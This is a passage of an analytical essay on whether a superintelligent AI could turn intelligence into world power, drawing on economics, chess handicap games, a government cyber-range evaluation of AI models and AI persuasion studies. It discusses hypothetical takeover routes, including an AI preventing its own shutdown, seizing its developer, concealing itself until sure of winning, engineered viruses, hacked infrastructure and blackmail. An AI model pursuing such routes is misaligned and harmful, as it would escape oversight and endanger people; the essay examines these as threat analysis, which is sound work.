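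An owner who sees trouble coming may be able to leave. Brin moved his residence to Nevada before the date that would have determined whether the billionaire tax applied to him. A machine might move between countries more easily than a person if it could copy itself to computers elsewhere, but it would still need someone there to supply the computers and electricity. Khodorkovsky could still think after he lost his company, but a machine would lose that ability along with its property if a government seized every computer it ran on.

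A superintelligence is vulnerable to confiscation as long as it depends on property that a government can find and seize. A machine that earned its money openly would be in this position at first, however intelligent it was. To escape, it would have to hide, win over the people who could order the seizure, or gain enough force to resist them.

### Experts whom money cannot identify

Even when everyone is willing to sell and no government interferes, a buyer may not know what to buy. Wentworth's essay is about this problem. Jeff Bezos, who Wentworth believed was the world's richest man at the time, could not buy a cure for cancer. Wentworth argues that there is probably some way to spend a billion dollars that would produce one within five years, and that somebody may even know what it is. But thousands of other people wrongly claim to know, many of them sincerely, and Bezos can't tell who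 is right.

Wentworth's historical example is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. In the same year, a dairy farmer protected his wife and children from the disease by infecting them with cowpox. The king could have afforded any treatment, but many healers claimed to have one, and he had no way to tell which one worked.

Wentworth illustrates the general principle with the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. A factory with a million tons of nitrogen but only a few grams of hydrogen can make only a few grams of ammonia. Economists call such inputs complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, and whichever is scarce limits the output. Wentworth thinks money and knowledge are complements too, and that knowledge becomes the scarce one surprisingly early, at an annual income in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Beyond that, he says,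 more money mostly buys more guesses.

Several readers replied that guesses can be worth buying. One pointed out that a president or a billionaire could fund many more laboratories and promising projects, and set up institutions to work out which ones deserve support. Another answered that review committees tend to favour senior insiders, who have a poor record of predicting where the next advances will come from. In his view, money cannot buy the ability to choose the right things to fund, because the hard evidence arrives too late to help.

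Money and the ability to judge proposals both improve a donor's chance of funding a cure. Suppose that 1,000 people each propose a cure, that exactly one proposal would work, and that testing each costs $1 billion. A donor who chooses at random has a 1% chance of funding the right one with $10 billion and a 10% chance with $100 billion. A donor who could rule out 990 of the failures beforehand could test the remaining ten for $10 billion and be certain of finding the cure.

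Another reader distinguished two claims that Wentworth treats as one. The examples support the weaker claim well, that things money can't buy may become the bottleneck. The stronger claim, that above some income knowledge is the main or only thing missing, is doubtful. A further commenter observed that somebody who knew exactly how to cure cancer would still need laboratories and machines to make the medicine, and Wentworth himself sets aside the problem of regulatory approval. His income threshold comes from his own experience and that of people he knows.

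This limit doesn't obviously bind a superintelligence, unlike voters' refusals and confiscation. Bezos has to rely on other people's judgement because he can't master oncology, statistics and cell biology in time to check their claims. A superintelligence would, by definition, be better at all three than the people it was assessing. It could read all 1,000 proposals, find the errors in most of them and spend its money on the rest. It would therefore get more out of the same fortune than any human owner, so billionaires are a poor guide to what it could do with their wealth.

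Some mistakes would still remain. Two proposals may both fit all existing measurements, in which case only an experiment can distinguish between them. The experiment may take years and needs patients who agree to take part. If all 1,000 proposals are wrong, judging them perfectly produces no cure, and the machine would have to find one that nobody has thought of.

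## When intelligence finds a path and when none exists

A machine looking for a cancer cure can succeed only if some treatment within its reach would work. Likewise, a machine looking for a way to take over the world needs an exploitable path, meaning an available sequence of actions that would achieve its aim and that others have not found or blocked. Intelligence helps an agent only where such a path exists, isn't yet obvious, and requires no more resources than the agent has.

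Neither intelligence nor wealth can produce a perpetual-motion machine, because physics rules it out. A shopkeeper who works out that umbrellas sell well in the rain gains little, because the shop next door has worked it out too. A student who designs a better chip factory can't build it unless somebody, such as a billionaire, gives her billions of dollars.

### Room for improvement in games

Games show the difference clearly because their rules fix which actions are available. In tic-tac-toe, two players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and an adult who has learned a good reply to every move can hold even a perfect player to a draw, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes. The game has no headroom, meaning no gap between the best performance so far and the best possible.

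Even the best human chess players turned out to have a lot of room for improvement, though nobody could have listed the better moves they were missing. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and programs have since become so strong that no human has a serious chance against them. Many strong players suspect that two perfect players would always draw, as they do at tic-tac-toe. Machines win because humans make mistakes, and they might never beat an opponent who made none.

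Even in a game with plenty of headroom, some positions are lost. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, Erik Hoel imagines playing chess against a superintelligence that has only its king and pawns. He expects that even an unpractised player would win by trading piece for piece. The machine would still see further ahead than its opponent, but it would have no good move to find. Hoel also guesses that great human players of StarCraft, a computer game in which players build armies in real time, would consistently beat a superintelligence that started 30 seconds late. He reports no such matches. The section "How far skill makes up for fewer resources" covers contests that people have actually played.

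Hoel calls the largest game of this kind Conquer the World. A lone agent starts with almost nothing while humanity's bases already cover the map, and he thinks no strategy wins consistently. One of his readers objected that this claim depends heavily on the word "consistently", and a conqueror would indeed need to win only once. But the reader's examples of people who came close were Genghis Khan and Alexander, who both began with vast resources, which somewhat supports Hoel. Another reader thought people were more likely to hand their decisions over to a machine voluntarily. In that case, the machine would start from a much better position than Hoel assumes.

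### Problems that are too easy or too hard

Richard Hanania's main objection to the fear of an AI takeover is that it overlooks diminishing returns to intelligence, an argument he applies to problems in general. He makes it in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, whose title refers to Bostrom's imaginary paperclip-making machine and the Chinese Communist Party. Hanania describes himself as a complete novice on AI and says his confidence is low. Marginal Revolution highlighted the passage on diminishing returns in *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* (February 2023).

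Intelligence can bring diminishing returns when a problem is too easy or too hard. Someone who understands that 5 × 5 = 25 wouldn't understand it any better with more intelligence. Hanania expects someone with an IQ of 120 to give a more sensible answer than someone with 80 about how the United States could bring democracy to China, but he doubts that 160 would improve on 120. He considers some goals hopeless, such as getting Xi Jinping to resign, move to America and dream of playing cornerback for the Kansas City Chiefs. He thinks most problems are too easy or too hard for intelligence to matter much, and that people overrate it because they focus on the few tasks that separate one human from another, such as writing a great novel.

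Hanania's own example of an ape that can't grasp 5 × 5 reveals a gap in this argument. Apes can't multiply or build a perpetual motion machine, but only the machine is impossible. Likewise, some of the things no human can do are impossible and others are just too hard for humans, and we can't tell which are which by comparing an IQ of 120 with one of 160. Hanania partly admits this by limiting his claim about Xi to intelligence "on the scales we're used to".

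In comments that Hanania later published with replies, one of his readers expected the returns to intelligence to differ from field to field. The reader doubted that even an IQ of 1,000 would solve the three-body problem, which is to predict how three objects move under one another's gravity, but thought it would be worth a great deal at a hedge fund.

Grace expects little headroom in tasks where humans already come close to the best possible result, such as reliably solving a Rubik's cube, or already get most of the value. For example, if today's forks are 95% as good as forks can be, the best possible fork is only about 5% better. She also expects little headroom where further improvement quickly becomes intractable, as in long-range weather forecasting.

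Grace expects a lot of headroom where doing a job faster is more valuable and thinking takes most of the time. She also expects it where theory suggests that the best possible performance is far above anything seen, and where humans use clumsy methods. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so even before calculators existed, someone could have predicted that machines would beat humans at arithmetic. Grace suspects that she uses her intuitions about water to think about macroeconomics, and a mind designed for economics might do much better.

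Contests are harder to classify. A small lead can decide the result, so there is always something to gain from improving, but if both sides improve, neither ends up better off. Grace imagines incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defence lawyers, with everything else unchanged. Her example assumes both sides have the machines. One of her readers replied that an AI doesn't need much headroom to do damage, since a slightly better military tactic could defeat a nation. A struggle for control of the world is also a contest, so the machine's lead over its opponents matters more than how far humans are from perfection. Grace guesses there is a lot of headroom overall, but she considers the question open.

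### Planning a takeover without a simulator

Hanania also doubts that a machine could work out a takeover in advance. Chess programs improve by playing themselves, which works because the simulated game is identical to the real one. A machine planning a takeover would have to practise on a model of society, and he thinks such models are very poor. He cites epidemiologists, who could say little about the course of Covid except that cases rise and fall in waves. Social complexity also grows faster than the number of people, since a party of three contains three pairs and a party of six contains 15. The machine would also have to test its model against reality, which Hanania says requires the control it is trying to get.

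Hanania's party example is weaker than his argument needs. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of guests, but he relies on a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith that, as he understands it, claims exponential growth, which is far faster. It is also sometimes possible to test a model without controlling what it describes, as astronomers have done for centuries with models of the planets. But politics offers fewer repeated cases than astronomy, and nobody has observed a machine taking over the world, so a plan for doing so would depend on a model that had never been tested under the conditions that matter most.

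A machine might not need a complete plan. It could first make sure nobody switched it off, then gain control of the company that built it, and take further opportunities as they came. Hanania replies that each step is harder than the one before, because fooling a few engineers is much easier than capturing a state. Going step by step would also give people time to adapt and to build other AIs to oppose it.

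Simple multiplication partly supports him. If a scheme has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the whole scheme works only 35% of the time. At 50% per step, it works about once in a thousand attempts. But at 99% per step it works 90% of the time, so the strength of his objection depends on how far the machine outclasses its opponents at each step.

### Many routes to the same end

Hanania had imagined a machine rising through Californian and then national politics. Many of his readers thought this was the wrong route, because killing people, or threatening to, takes much less understanding of society than governing them. They suggested engineered diseases and armies of robots, and Hanania added hacked infrastructure and blackmail. He accepted the general point: "Only one way of killing or threatening to kill humanity has to work."

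Another reader compared the machine's task to driving from Los Angeles to New York. A driver can get a long way by heading roughly north-east and correcting course whenever a crash looks likely in the next five seconds, without modelling how thousands of other motorists will interact. Hanania conceded that he had thought complexity theory was a useful way to look at the problem, "but that seems wrong now".

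He may have conceded too much. Other motorists are also trying to avoid a crash and will brake for a car that drifts into their lane, whereas people would try to stop a machine from seizing power. In the same reader's better example, a president can kill millions by ordering a nuclear strike, without modelling any of them. But the president can do this because of the office, and a machine would first have to get that authority or find a way round it.

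Having many routes is also less useful if they share a weak point. Several of the readers' plans depend on making a virus in a laboratory, so strict control of laboratories would obstruct all of those plans. A machine that killed everyone would then have to run the power stations and repair the servers it depended on, so before acting it would need capable robots or helpers who would survive. One sceptical reader compared the whole discussion to saying that "if magic existed, wizards would be powerful". Plans like these may be possible, but they would require far more than the ingenious idea at their centre.

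### A model of the search

A simple model separates what money contributes from what intelligence contributes. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a share *f* of all plans would work if somebody carried them out, and that the agent can afford a share *a* of those. A plan drawn at random then has a probability of *af* of being both workable and affordable. If the agent examines *k* plans, drawn independently, the chance that none of them is any use is (1 − *af*) multiplied by itself *k* times. Its chance of finding at least one good plan is therefore

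$$P = 1 - (1 - af)^k$$

| Share of plans that are workable and affordable (*af*) | 1,000 plans examined | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | 63% | 99.995% |
| One in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When one plan in a million is good, an agent that examines a million plans will find one on average, but its chance of finding at least one is only 63%. When *af* is zero, searching is useless. This can be because no plan would work or because the agent can't afford any that would, and money might help only in the second case.

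Wealth mainly raises *a*, and intelligence mainly raises *k*. But wealth can also raise *k*, since a rich person can hire analysts to examine more plans, and intelligence can also raise *a*, since a clever person can find a cheaper way to do the same thing. As long as the chance of success is small, it is roughly *a* × *f* × *k*, so making ten times as many plans affordable helps about as much as examining ten times as many.

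However, *a* can't go above 1, so somebody who can already afford every workable plan gains nothing from another billion dollars. Suppose one plan in a billion would work. A trillionaire who could afford all the workable plans but examined only 1,000 possibilities would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding one. A machine that could afford only one workable plan in a thousand, but examined ten trillion possibilities, would almost certainly succeed. A machine could therefore rule the world if billionaires fail to do so because they examine too few plans, but not if they fail because no plan would work (*f* is zero).

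Real planners start from ideas that look promising rather than drawing plans at random, and the psychologist Steven Pinker thinks this matters much more than speed. In a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Hanania quotes, Pinker notes that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster would hardly help.

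Suppose a plan consists of 20 yes-or-no choices and only one combination works. About one plan in a million then succeeds, and each further choice halves that share. An agent that thinks a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time. Knowing the right answer to ten of the choices beforehand would help it just as much.

Pinker adds that laboratories and clinical trials produce data at a rate set by the world, so speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science by as much. Hanania calls this a better version of his own argument. He thinks this limit might delay a dangerous superintelligence, but that it doesn't rule one out.

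The model also assumes that an agent who examines a plan learns for certain whether it would work. When good plans are rare, even a low error rate can mean that most approved plans would fail. Suppose that one plan in a million is good and that the agent wrongly approves one bad plan in every thousand. Out of a million plans, it will approve about 1,000 that would fail and one that would work, so the first plan it approves has a 0.1% chance of success. To be 99.9% sure of an approved plan, it would have to wrongly approve only one bad plan in a billion. Hanania's doubts about simulating society therefore still matter for a machine that can examine any number of plans.

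The machine could find out by trying plans, but failures warn opponents. If each failed attempt had a 10% chance of getting the machine shut down, its chance of surviving 50 failures would be about 0.5%. Opponents also close the routes they notice, which lowers *f* during the search. Plans are rarely independent, either. If a thousand of them need the same laboratory, examining all thousand may be little better than examining one.

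### Flaws that offer nobody a profit

Rivals can also close a route by using it first, as happens constantly in financial markets. Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about when to expect this, and a review on Slate Star Codex illustrates the idea with a $20 bill. Someone who finds the bill on a pavement may be lucky. But if it has been lying in Grand Central Station for a week, something must be wrong with it, because thousands of people have walked past without taking it.

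Similarly, if traders could tell that a share was about to rise, they would buy it immediately and push up the price. Economists call a price efficient when nobody can use the available information to predict whether it will rise or fall on average.

Yudkowsky distinguishes between a price being wrong and someone being able to profit from the error. Optimistic buyers may bid up the houses in an oil town even though the local oil business is about to collapse. An investor who foresees a fall in a share can sell it short, by borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later for less. Nobody can do that with a particular house. Its owner can sell at the inflated price, but everyone else can only decline to buy, so the price can stay wrong for a long time.

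During the 2016 presidential campaign, Yudkowsky noticed that one betting market, PredictIt, gave Hillary Clinton a 60% chance of winning while another, Betfair, gave her 80%. Betting on Clinton at 60 cents on PredictIt and on Donald Trump at 20 cents on Betfair would have cost 80 cents and paid a dollar if either won, a return of 25%. But PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals and limited each bet to $850. Winnings were taxable, and American rules restricted betting on foreign markets. Yudkowsky worked out that buying Clinton on PredictIt would earn him little more than $30, which wasn't worth the trouble.

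Whether a price is efficient depends on who is trying to predict it. A superintelligence might well predict share prices that no fund manager can. But intelligence alone wouldn't let it exceed a betting limit or short somebody else's house.

Governments and central banks have flaws of this kind too. Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan had cost its country trillions of dollars by creating too little money. He couldn't get rich from this belief because only the bank could change the policy, and share prices rose sharply as soon as investors learned that it would.

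Yudkowsky's example is weaker than he suggested. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked his claim that Japan's output had been falling until the new policy revived it. The official figures showed no fall before 2013 apart from the global recession, and no clear change of trend afterwards. Hausman and Wieland (2015), in a paper for Brookings, found that the policy continued to weaken the yen and raise share prices in 2014 but had muted effects outside financial markets. An outsider who thinks he has found a trillion-dollar mistake may misjudge its size, and a machine could make the same error.

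Other opportunities survive because they are expensive to reach. *Activation Energies and Uncertainty*, named after the energy needed to start a chemical reaction, is about whether people who shouldn't expect easy money could get money that is harder to make. SpaceX came close to bankruptcy before it first reached orbit in 2008. A cleverer founder with less wealth might have run out of money before the rocket worked.

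Some paths stay open because nobody is competing for the result. Yudkowsky's wife had a winter depression that ordinary light boxes didn't relieve, so he put up more than 100 bright bulbs around their home, and he says this mostly cured it. One case without a control group is weak medical evidence, but he was free to try this because no rival gained anything by stopping him.

States, parties and companies constantly compete for power over the world, so if a person of ordinary ability could see and afford a route to it, somebody has probably already taken or blocked that route. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine slightly cleverer than its rivals would find an easy way to take over. It is a much weaker reason if the machine is far cleverer, because competition removes only the opportunities that competitors can see.

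### How anyone could know that no path exists

It is difficult to prove that no path exists, though in tic-tac-toe a person can check every line of play, and physics settles some other cases. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* argues that the physics of energy production is so constrained and so well understood that a superintelligence would probably build only things humans had at least considered. It could still gain an advantage by building them first. People considered flying machines for centuries before anyone built one, and the first army with aircraft would have had a large advantage over the others.

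Chaos makes some predictions impossible. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, imagine a mind with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubled every day, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about ten days, however clever the forecaster. Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos also limits predictions of what a human brain will do. Hoel asks how a machine could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather.

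However, a planner can choose what to depend on. In the forum thread *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter replied that one would ask a superintelligence for plans that "do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". One of Hoel's readers similarly noted that the weather doesn't matter to a plan that works in rain or sunshine. But these plans usually need slack, such as spare supplies, a second attempt, or enough force to absorb a surprise. Slack costs money, so a poor agent has fewer of these plans to choose from.

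Most real situations are too complicated to settle by checking every option or by appealing to physics. The glossary entry *Rich domain* calls a domain rich if people can't search all of its best strategies and can't easily prove that a given goal is out of reach. It places abstract tic-tac-toe at one end of a scale, the real world at the other, and a real-world game of tic-tac-toe in between. Someone playing at a table has options outside the rules of the game, such as distracting her opponent or paying him to lose. The entry also describes a program that evolved electronic circuits by trial and error. Its task was to make a clock circuit, which it did by turning transistors into a radio.

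One of Hanania's readers said he couldn't predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, but could easily predict who would win. If so, a sceptic can't show that a machine has no path to power just by pointing out that nobody can describe one. But people trust Carlsen to win because he has won so many games from an equal start. If he had only a king and pawns against a strong amateur, they would want to know how he planned to win.

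The failure of every past attempt to rule the world doesn't show whether a workable plan exists either. Suppose people have considered a million plans and none was any good. If one plan in ten million were workable and affordable, there would have been a 90% chance of this result, yet a machine that examined a billion plans would almost certainly find a good one. If no such plan existed, people would also have found none, and the machine would fail however many plans it examined.

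Hanania told the reader who mentioned Carlsen that even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, people can try to work out which paths would be easiest for it and close those, which might at least buy time. He thought research on engineering viruses was an obvious candidate. Closing such paths makes a takeover less likely if one is possible at all, but people can close only the paths they have thought of.

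## How far skill makes up for fewer resources

Even where a path is open, an agent may have to beat opponents with far more resources. Hoel guesses that an unpractised chess player would beat a superintelligence left with a king and pawns, which is a guess about how much material skill can replace. Chess players can measure this because they have long played games in which the better player starts with less material.

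### An amateur against Stockfish

When two chess players are badly mismatched, the stronger one can give "odds" by removing some of their own pieces before the game. By the usual count, a pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine. A full set without the king is worth 39 points, so a player who gives queen odds starts with 30.

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. A player rated 400 points higher than their opponent should score about ten times as much, and one rated 800 points higher should score about a hundred times as much. A master is rated around 2200, and Magnus Carlsen about 2850.

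In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used handicap games to test the idea that nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. Robert Miles, an AI safety communicator, had illustrated that idea with an amateur facing a grandmaster. Titotal, a casual player with an estimated rating of 1100, played against Stockfish 14, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3549. At those ratings, the amateur would be expected to win about one in 1.3 million games from an equal start.

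Against the chess engine Stockfish, titotal won nine games out of ten with an extra queen. With two extra bishops, titotal won two games and lost two. With an extra rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, and played about 30 more before winning. Stockfish won every game in which titotal had an extra knight. Four games are too few to estimate the success rate with two extra bishops precisely, since two wins would be unsurprising whether the true rate was 20% or 80%.

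The winning method was to avoid serious blunders and swap pieces at every chance. A player with 39 points of material against 30 has a 30% lead. Once both sides have lost all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 against 18, a 50% lead. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left to set traps with. The extra rook was much less useful because a rook starts in the corner and usually matters only late in the game. By the time titotal could use it, Stockfish had won back most of the difference.

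The value of extra material in chess also depends on the skill of the player who has it. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight makes up for a rating gap of about 1,000 points when the weaker player is as strong as an international master, but perhaps 50 points between average eight-year-olds, who constantly lose pieces by accident. As a child, titotal often lost games in which their father, a strong player, started without his queen.

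In titotal's experiment, an extra queen was enough to beat Stockfish, which refutes the claim that a much smarter player always wins. But Stockfish was built to play from an equal start, and its result at queen odds turned out to be a poor guide to how well a chess program can play without a queen.

### Engines trained to play from behind

Developers working with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, have since built versions specifically for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that they trained the engine's neural network on knight-odds games against a program that imitated strong human play, so the network could learn which positions such players tend to mishandle. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters. The new Leela version won 14 games and lost 2 in an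 unofficial 18-game match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

Kaufman helps tune these engines and runs them on his home computers. He reported many of the later results in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) and in Leela Chess Zero project posts such as *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means each player starts with three minutes and gains two seconds with every move.

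| Engine plays without | Time per player | Human opponents | Engine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Slow ("classical") limit | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | 1 win, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | 15 min + 10 s | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Fabiano Caruana, world number two | 8.5 points to 0.5 |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
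| Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Queen (human lacks a knight) | 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 14 points to 20 |
| Queen | 1 min | Online players rated over 3000 | 338 wins, 50 draws, 58 losses |

The rook games at the longest time limit, played in Jerusalem in November 2025, are the most careful test of the larger handicaps. The organisers offered prize money and took steps to rule out cheating, and most of the humans moved pieces on real boards. The engine used only a few seconds a move and played up to a dozen games at once. Its score corresponds to a rating of about 2320. Every human who won had an accuracy score of at least 97%, and some lost with 90% to 92%. A player who starts a rook ahead doesn't need to play brilliantly to win, but must make almost no errors over a long game.

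Xiong's win in March 2026 came in an open challenge with a $300 prize. Two other grandmasters and nine international masters tried at the same time limit, but only one other player came close to an even score. The engine started in a position where a human master would normally resign, yet beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

Time limits mattered a great deal. The Leela Chess Zero post compared the rook games in Jerusalem with those against top grandmasters and found that the engine performed about 600 rating points better when its opponents had three minutes than when they had 90 minutes. It estimates that at slow time limits like the one in Jerusalem, an international master rated about 2400 would break even against the engine at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would break even at knight odds. In fast games at queen odds, a human would need to be close to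 international master strength to break even. The amateur who beat Stockfish nine times out of ten was more than 1,000 points below that level. The comparison isn't exact, because that amateur didn't play under the same time pressure, but a large part of the difference must come from how the engines play.

### Betting on the opponent's mistakes

An engine like Leela chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. Each step of the search adds one position, called a node, and the search keeps returning to the moves that have looked best so far for the player making them. Given enough steps, it finds the opponent's best defence to every plan and rates the plan against that defence.

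Assuming that the opponent will defend perfectly works well in an even game, but it causes trouble when the engine starts without a queen. Every move then loses against perfect defence, so a deep search rates a clever trap no higher than a pointless move. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) measured the effect at queen odds against a fixed opponent. With standard search, the engine won 23% of its games when it examined 100 nodes per move, 35% at 800 nodes, and only 25% at 20,000. It did worse at 20,000 nodes than at 800 because the deeper search overestimated the opponent's skill.

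Joshi's remedy is to limit how well the engine expects its opponent to play. The search explores the opponent's replies normally for a small number of visits, *N*, and then freezes the proportions. From then on, it picks each reply *a* with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{N(a)}{N}$$

where *N(a)* is the number of visits that reply had received before the freeze. The engine still searches its own moves as deeply as it can.

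Suppose the engine is evaluating a trap and *N* is 5. The natural reply, which falls into the trap, gets four visits, and the reply that escapes gets one. If the trap gives the engine an expected score of 0.6 when it works and nothing when it fails, the frozen search values the trap at 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. A standard search would eventually settle on the escape and value the trap at zero, so it would choose a dull move worth 0.1 instead. With the new method, the engine won 37% of its games at 100 nodes, 58% at 800 and 82% at 20,000.

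The method relies on the opponent making mistakes, so it would fail against someone who always found the escape. For this reason, a participant in Kaufman's (2025) thread, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, thought such play would probably do less well against other engines. Kaufman disagreed in part. The odds engines also avoid swapping pieces, which is the opposite of titotal's method, and he argued that this is right against any opponent because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4.

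Humans can look for weaknesses too. The knight-odds engine does not avoid well-known openings, and *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how one player beat it with an old gambit. In Kaufman's thread, an amateur named Pablo Restrepo posted three fast games at rook odds, all drawn. He blocked the position with pawns and moved his king back and forth, in one game for most of 125 moves. The engine tends to accept repetition when it is still behind, so these games don't prove that it had no way through, but they do suggest that avoiding a loss is easier than winning. People facing a machine that was trying to rule them would have the easier task, at least for as long as they could keep blocking it.

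### What chess leaves out

Chess has fixed rules, but as titotal points out, the real world has secrets, betrayals, new technology and far more possible strategies, all of which favour the more intelligent side. One reader added that humans may never get to use their greater resources, since an AI would not reveal itself until it was sure of winning. Another noted that strategy games often give the computer extra resources at the hardest levels, and good human players beat it anyway.

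Some of these differences can also help the side with more resources. People can hide alarms from a machine and build traps that look like opportunities. They can also use other machines, whereas the players in Jerusalem were forbidden to consult an engine. titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI that cooperates with people and has their resources might defeat a much more intelligent one that doesn't. The engine can also lose a hundred games and play the next one at full strength, while an AI that failed once in an attempt to take power might not get a second try.

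The size of the handicap is a more serious problem for the analogy. A player who gives knight odds starts with 92% of the opponent's material, and one who gives queen odds starts with 77%. A machine on a few rented servers would have a tiny fraction of what the world's governments own. titotal notes that outnumbered generals have often won, so having 30% more people would not give humanity an advantage equal to an extra queen, but also that a machine would find it "somewhat hard to outthink a missile" aimed at the building where it runs. We can't infer from games at knight or queen odds what would happen when one side has a million times the resources of the other.

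### Attacks on a simulated network

Computer security is closer to the real contest, because an attacker with little equipment can sometimes take over a large organisation's systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well AI models do this on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around to controlling the whole network, and the institute estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours.

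Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to finish. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In the institute's later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

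A small gain in reliability per step can greatly increase the chance of completing all 32 steps. If every step were equally likely to succeed and independent of the others, an attacker would need a success rate of about 96% per step to finish 30% of the time, and about 98% to finish 60% of the time. Ten attempts are too few to measure either figure closely, but this compounding is one reason an attacker only slightly better than its predecessor can seem to improve abruptly.

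The network was an easy target, however. The AI Security Institute notes that it had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real networks often have. Setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the testers had given the model network access and told it to attack. They conclude that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems on its own once somebody had given it access, but they cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

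Even moderately alert defenders could make a large difference. Suppose they had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step. An attacker that never made a mistake would then complete all 32 steps only about 19% of the time, and one that would otherwise finish 60% of its attempts would succeed in about 12%. These numbers are invented, and a skilled attacker would try to take fewer or quieter steps, but the example shows why it is hard to predict an attacker's performance on a guarded network from its score on an unguarded one.

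Money mattered on the attacking side as well. The institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that its users pay for. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the cap, and the institute expects that a larger budget would have helped, so even this test does not measure intelligence alone.

### Persuasion against champion debaters

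A machine with no property could get people to use theirs on its behalf if it were persuasive enough. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a human or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

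The researchers gave the debaters time and incentive to do well. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research, and the best persuader stood to win £1,000. For a second experiment, 43 of them returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have said in their place.

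| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved opinion by about 13 points in the first experiment. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. Once the researchers allowed for chance, no single debater or online worker had a larger estimated effect than the AI. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give their own money to Save the Children.

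Much of the AI's lead came from speed and volume. Debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write them. The AI averaged 294 words and began to answer in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues shortened the AI's replies to about 51 words and slowed it to about 92 seconds per reply, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points. The slowed AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. But these results don't suggest that it had found arguments humans couldn't, and the researchers attribute its normal advantage to the amount of information it can supply.

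The experiments tested only text messages, so the human persuaders could not use their voice, face or reputation. Each participant heard from one side at a time, but in an election a rival would argue back, perhaps also with an AI. The AI's lead was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). The people it persuaded had agreed to take part in a study and had little to lose by changing their minds. Getting a bank official to release funds, or an engineer to disable a safeguard, would mean overcoming training, rules and the fear of dismissal. The donations are better evidence than the opinion ratings because they cost the donors money, but giving to a well-known charity is still easy to agree to.

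### Cortés and Pizarro

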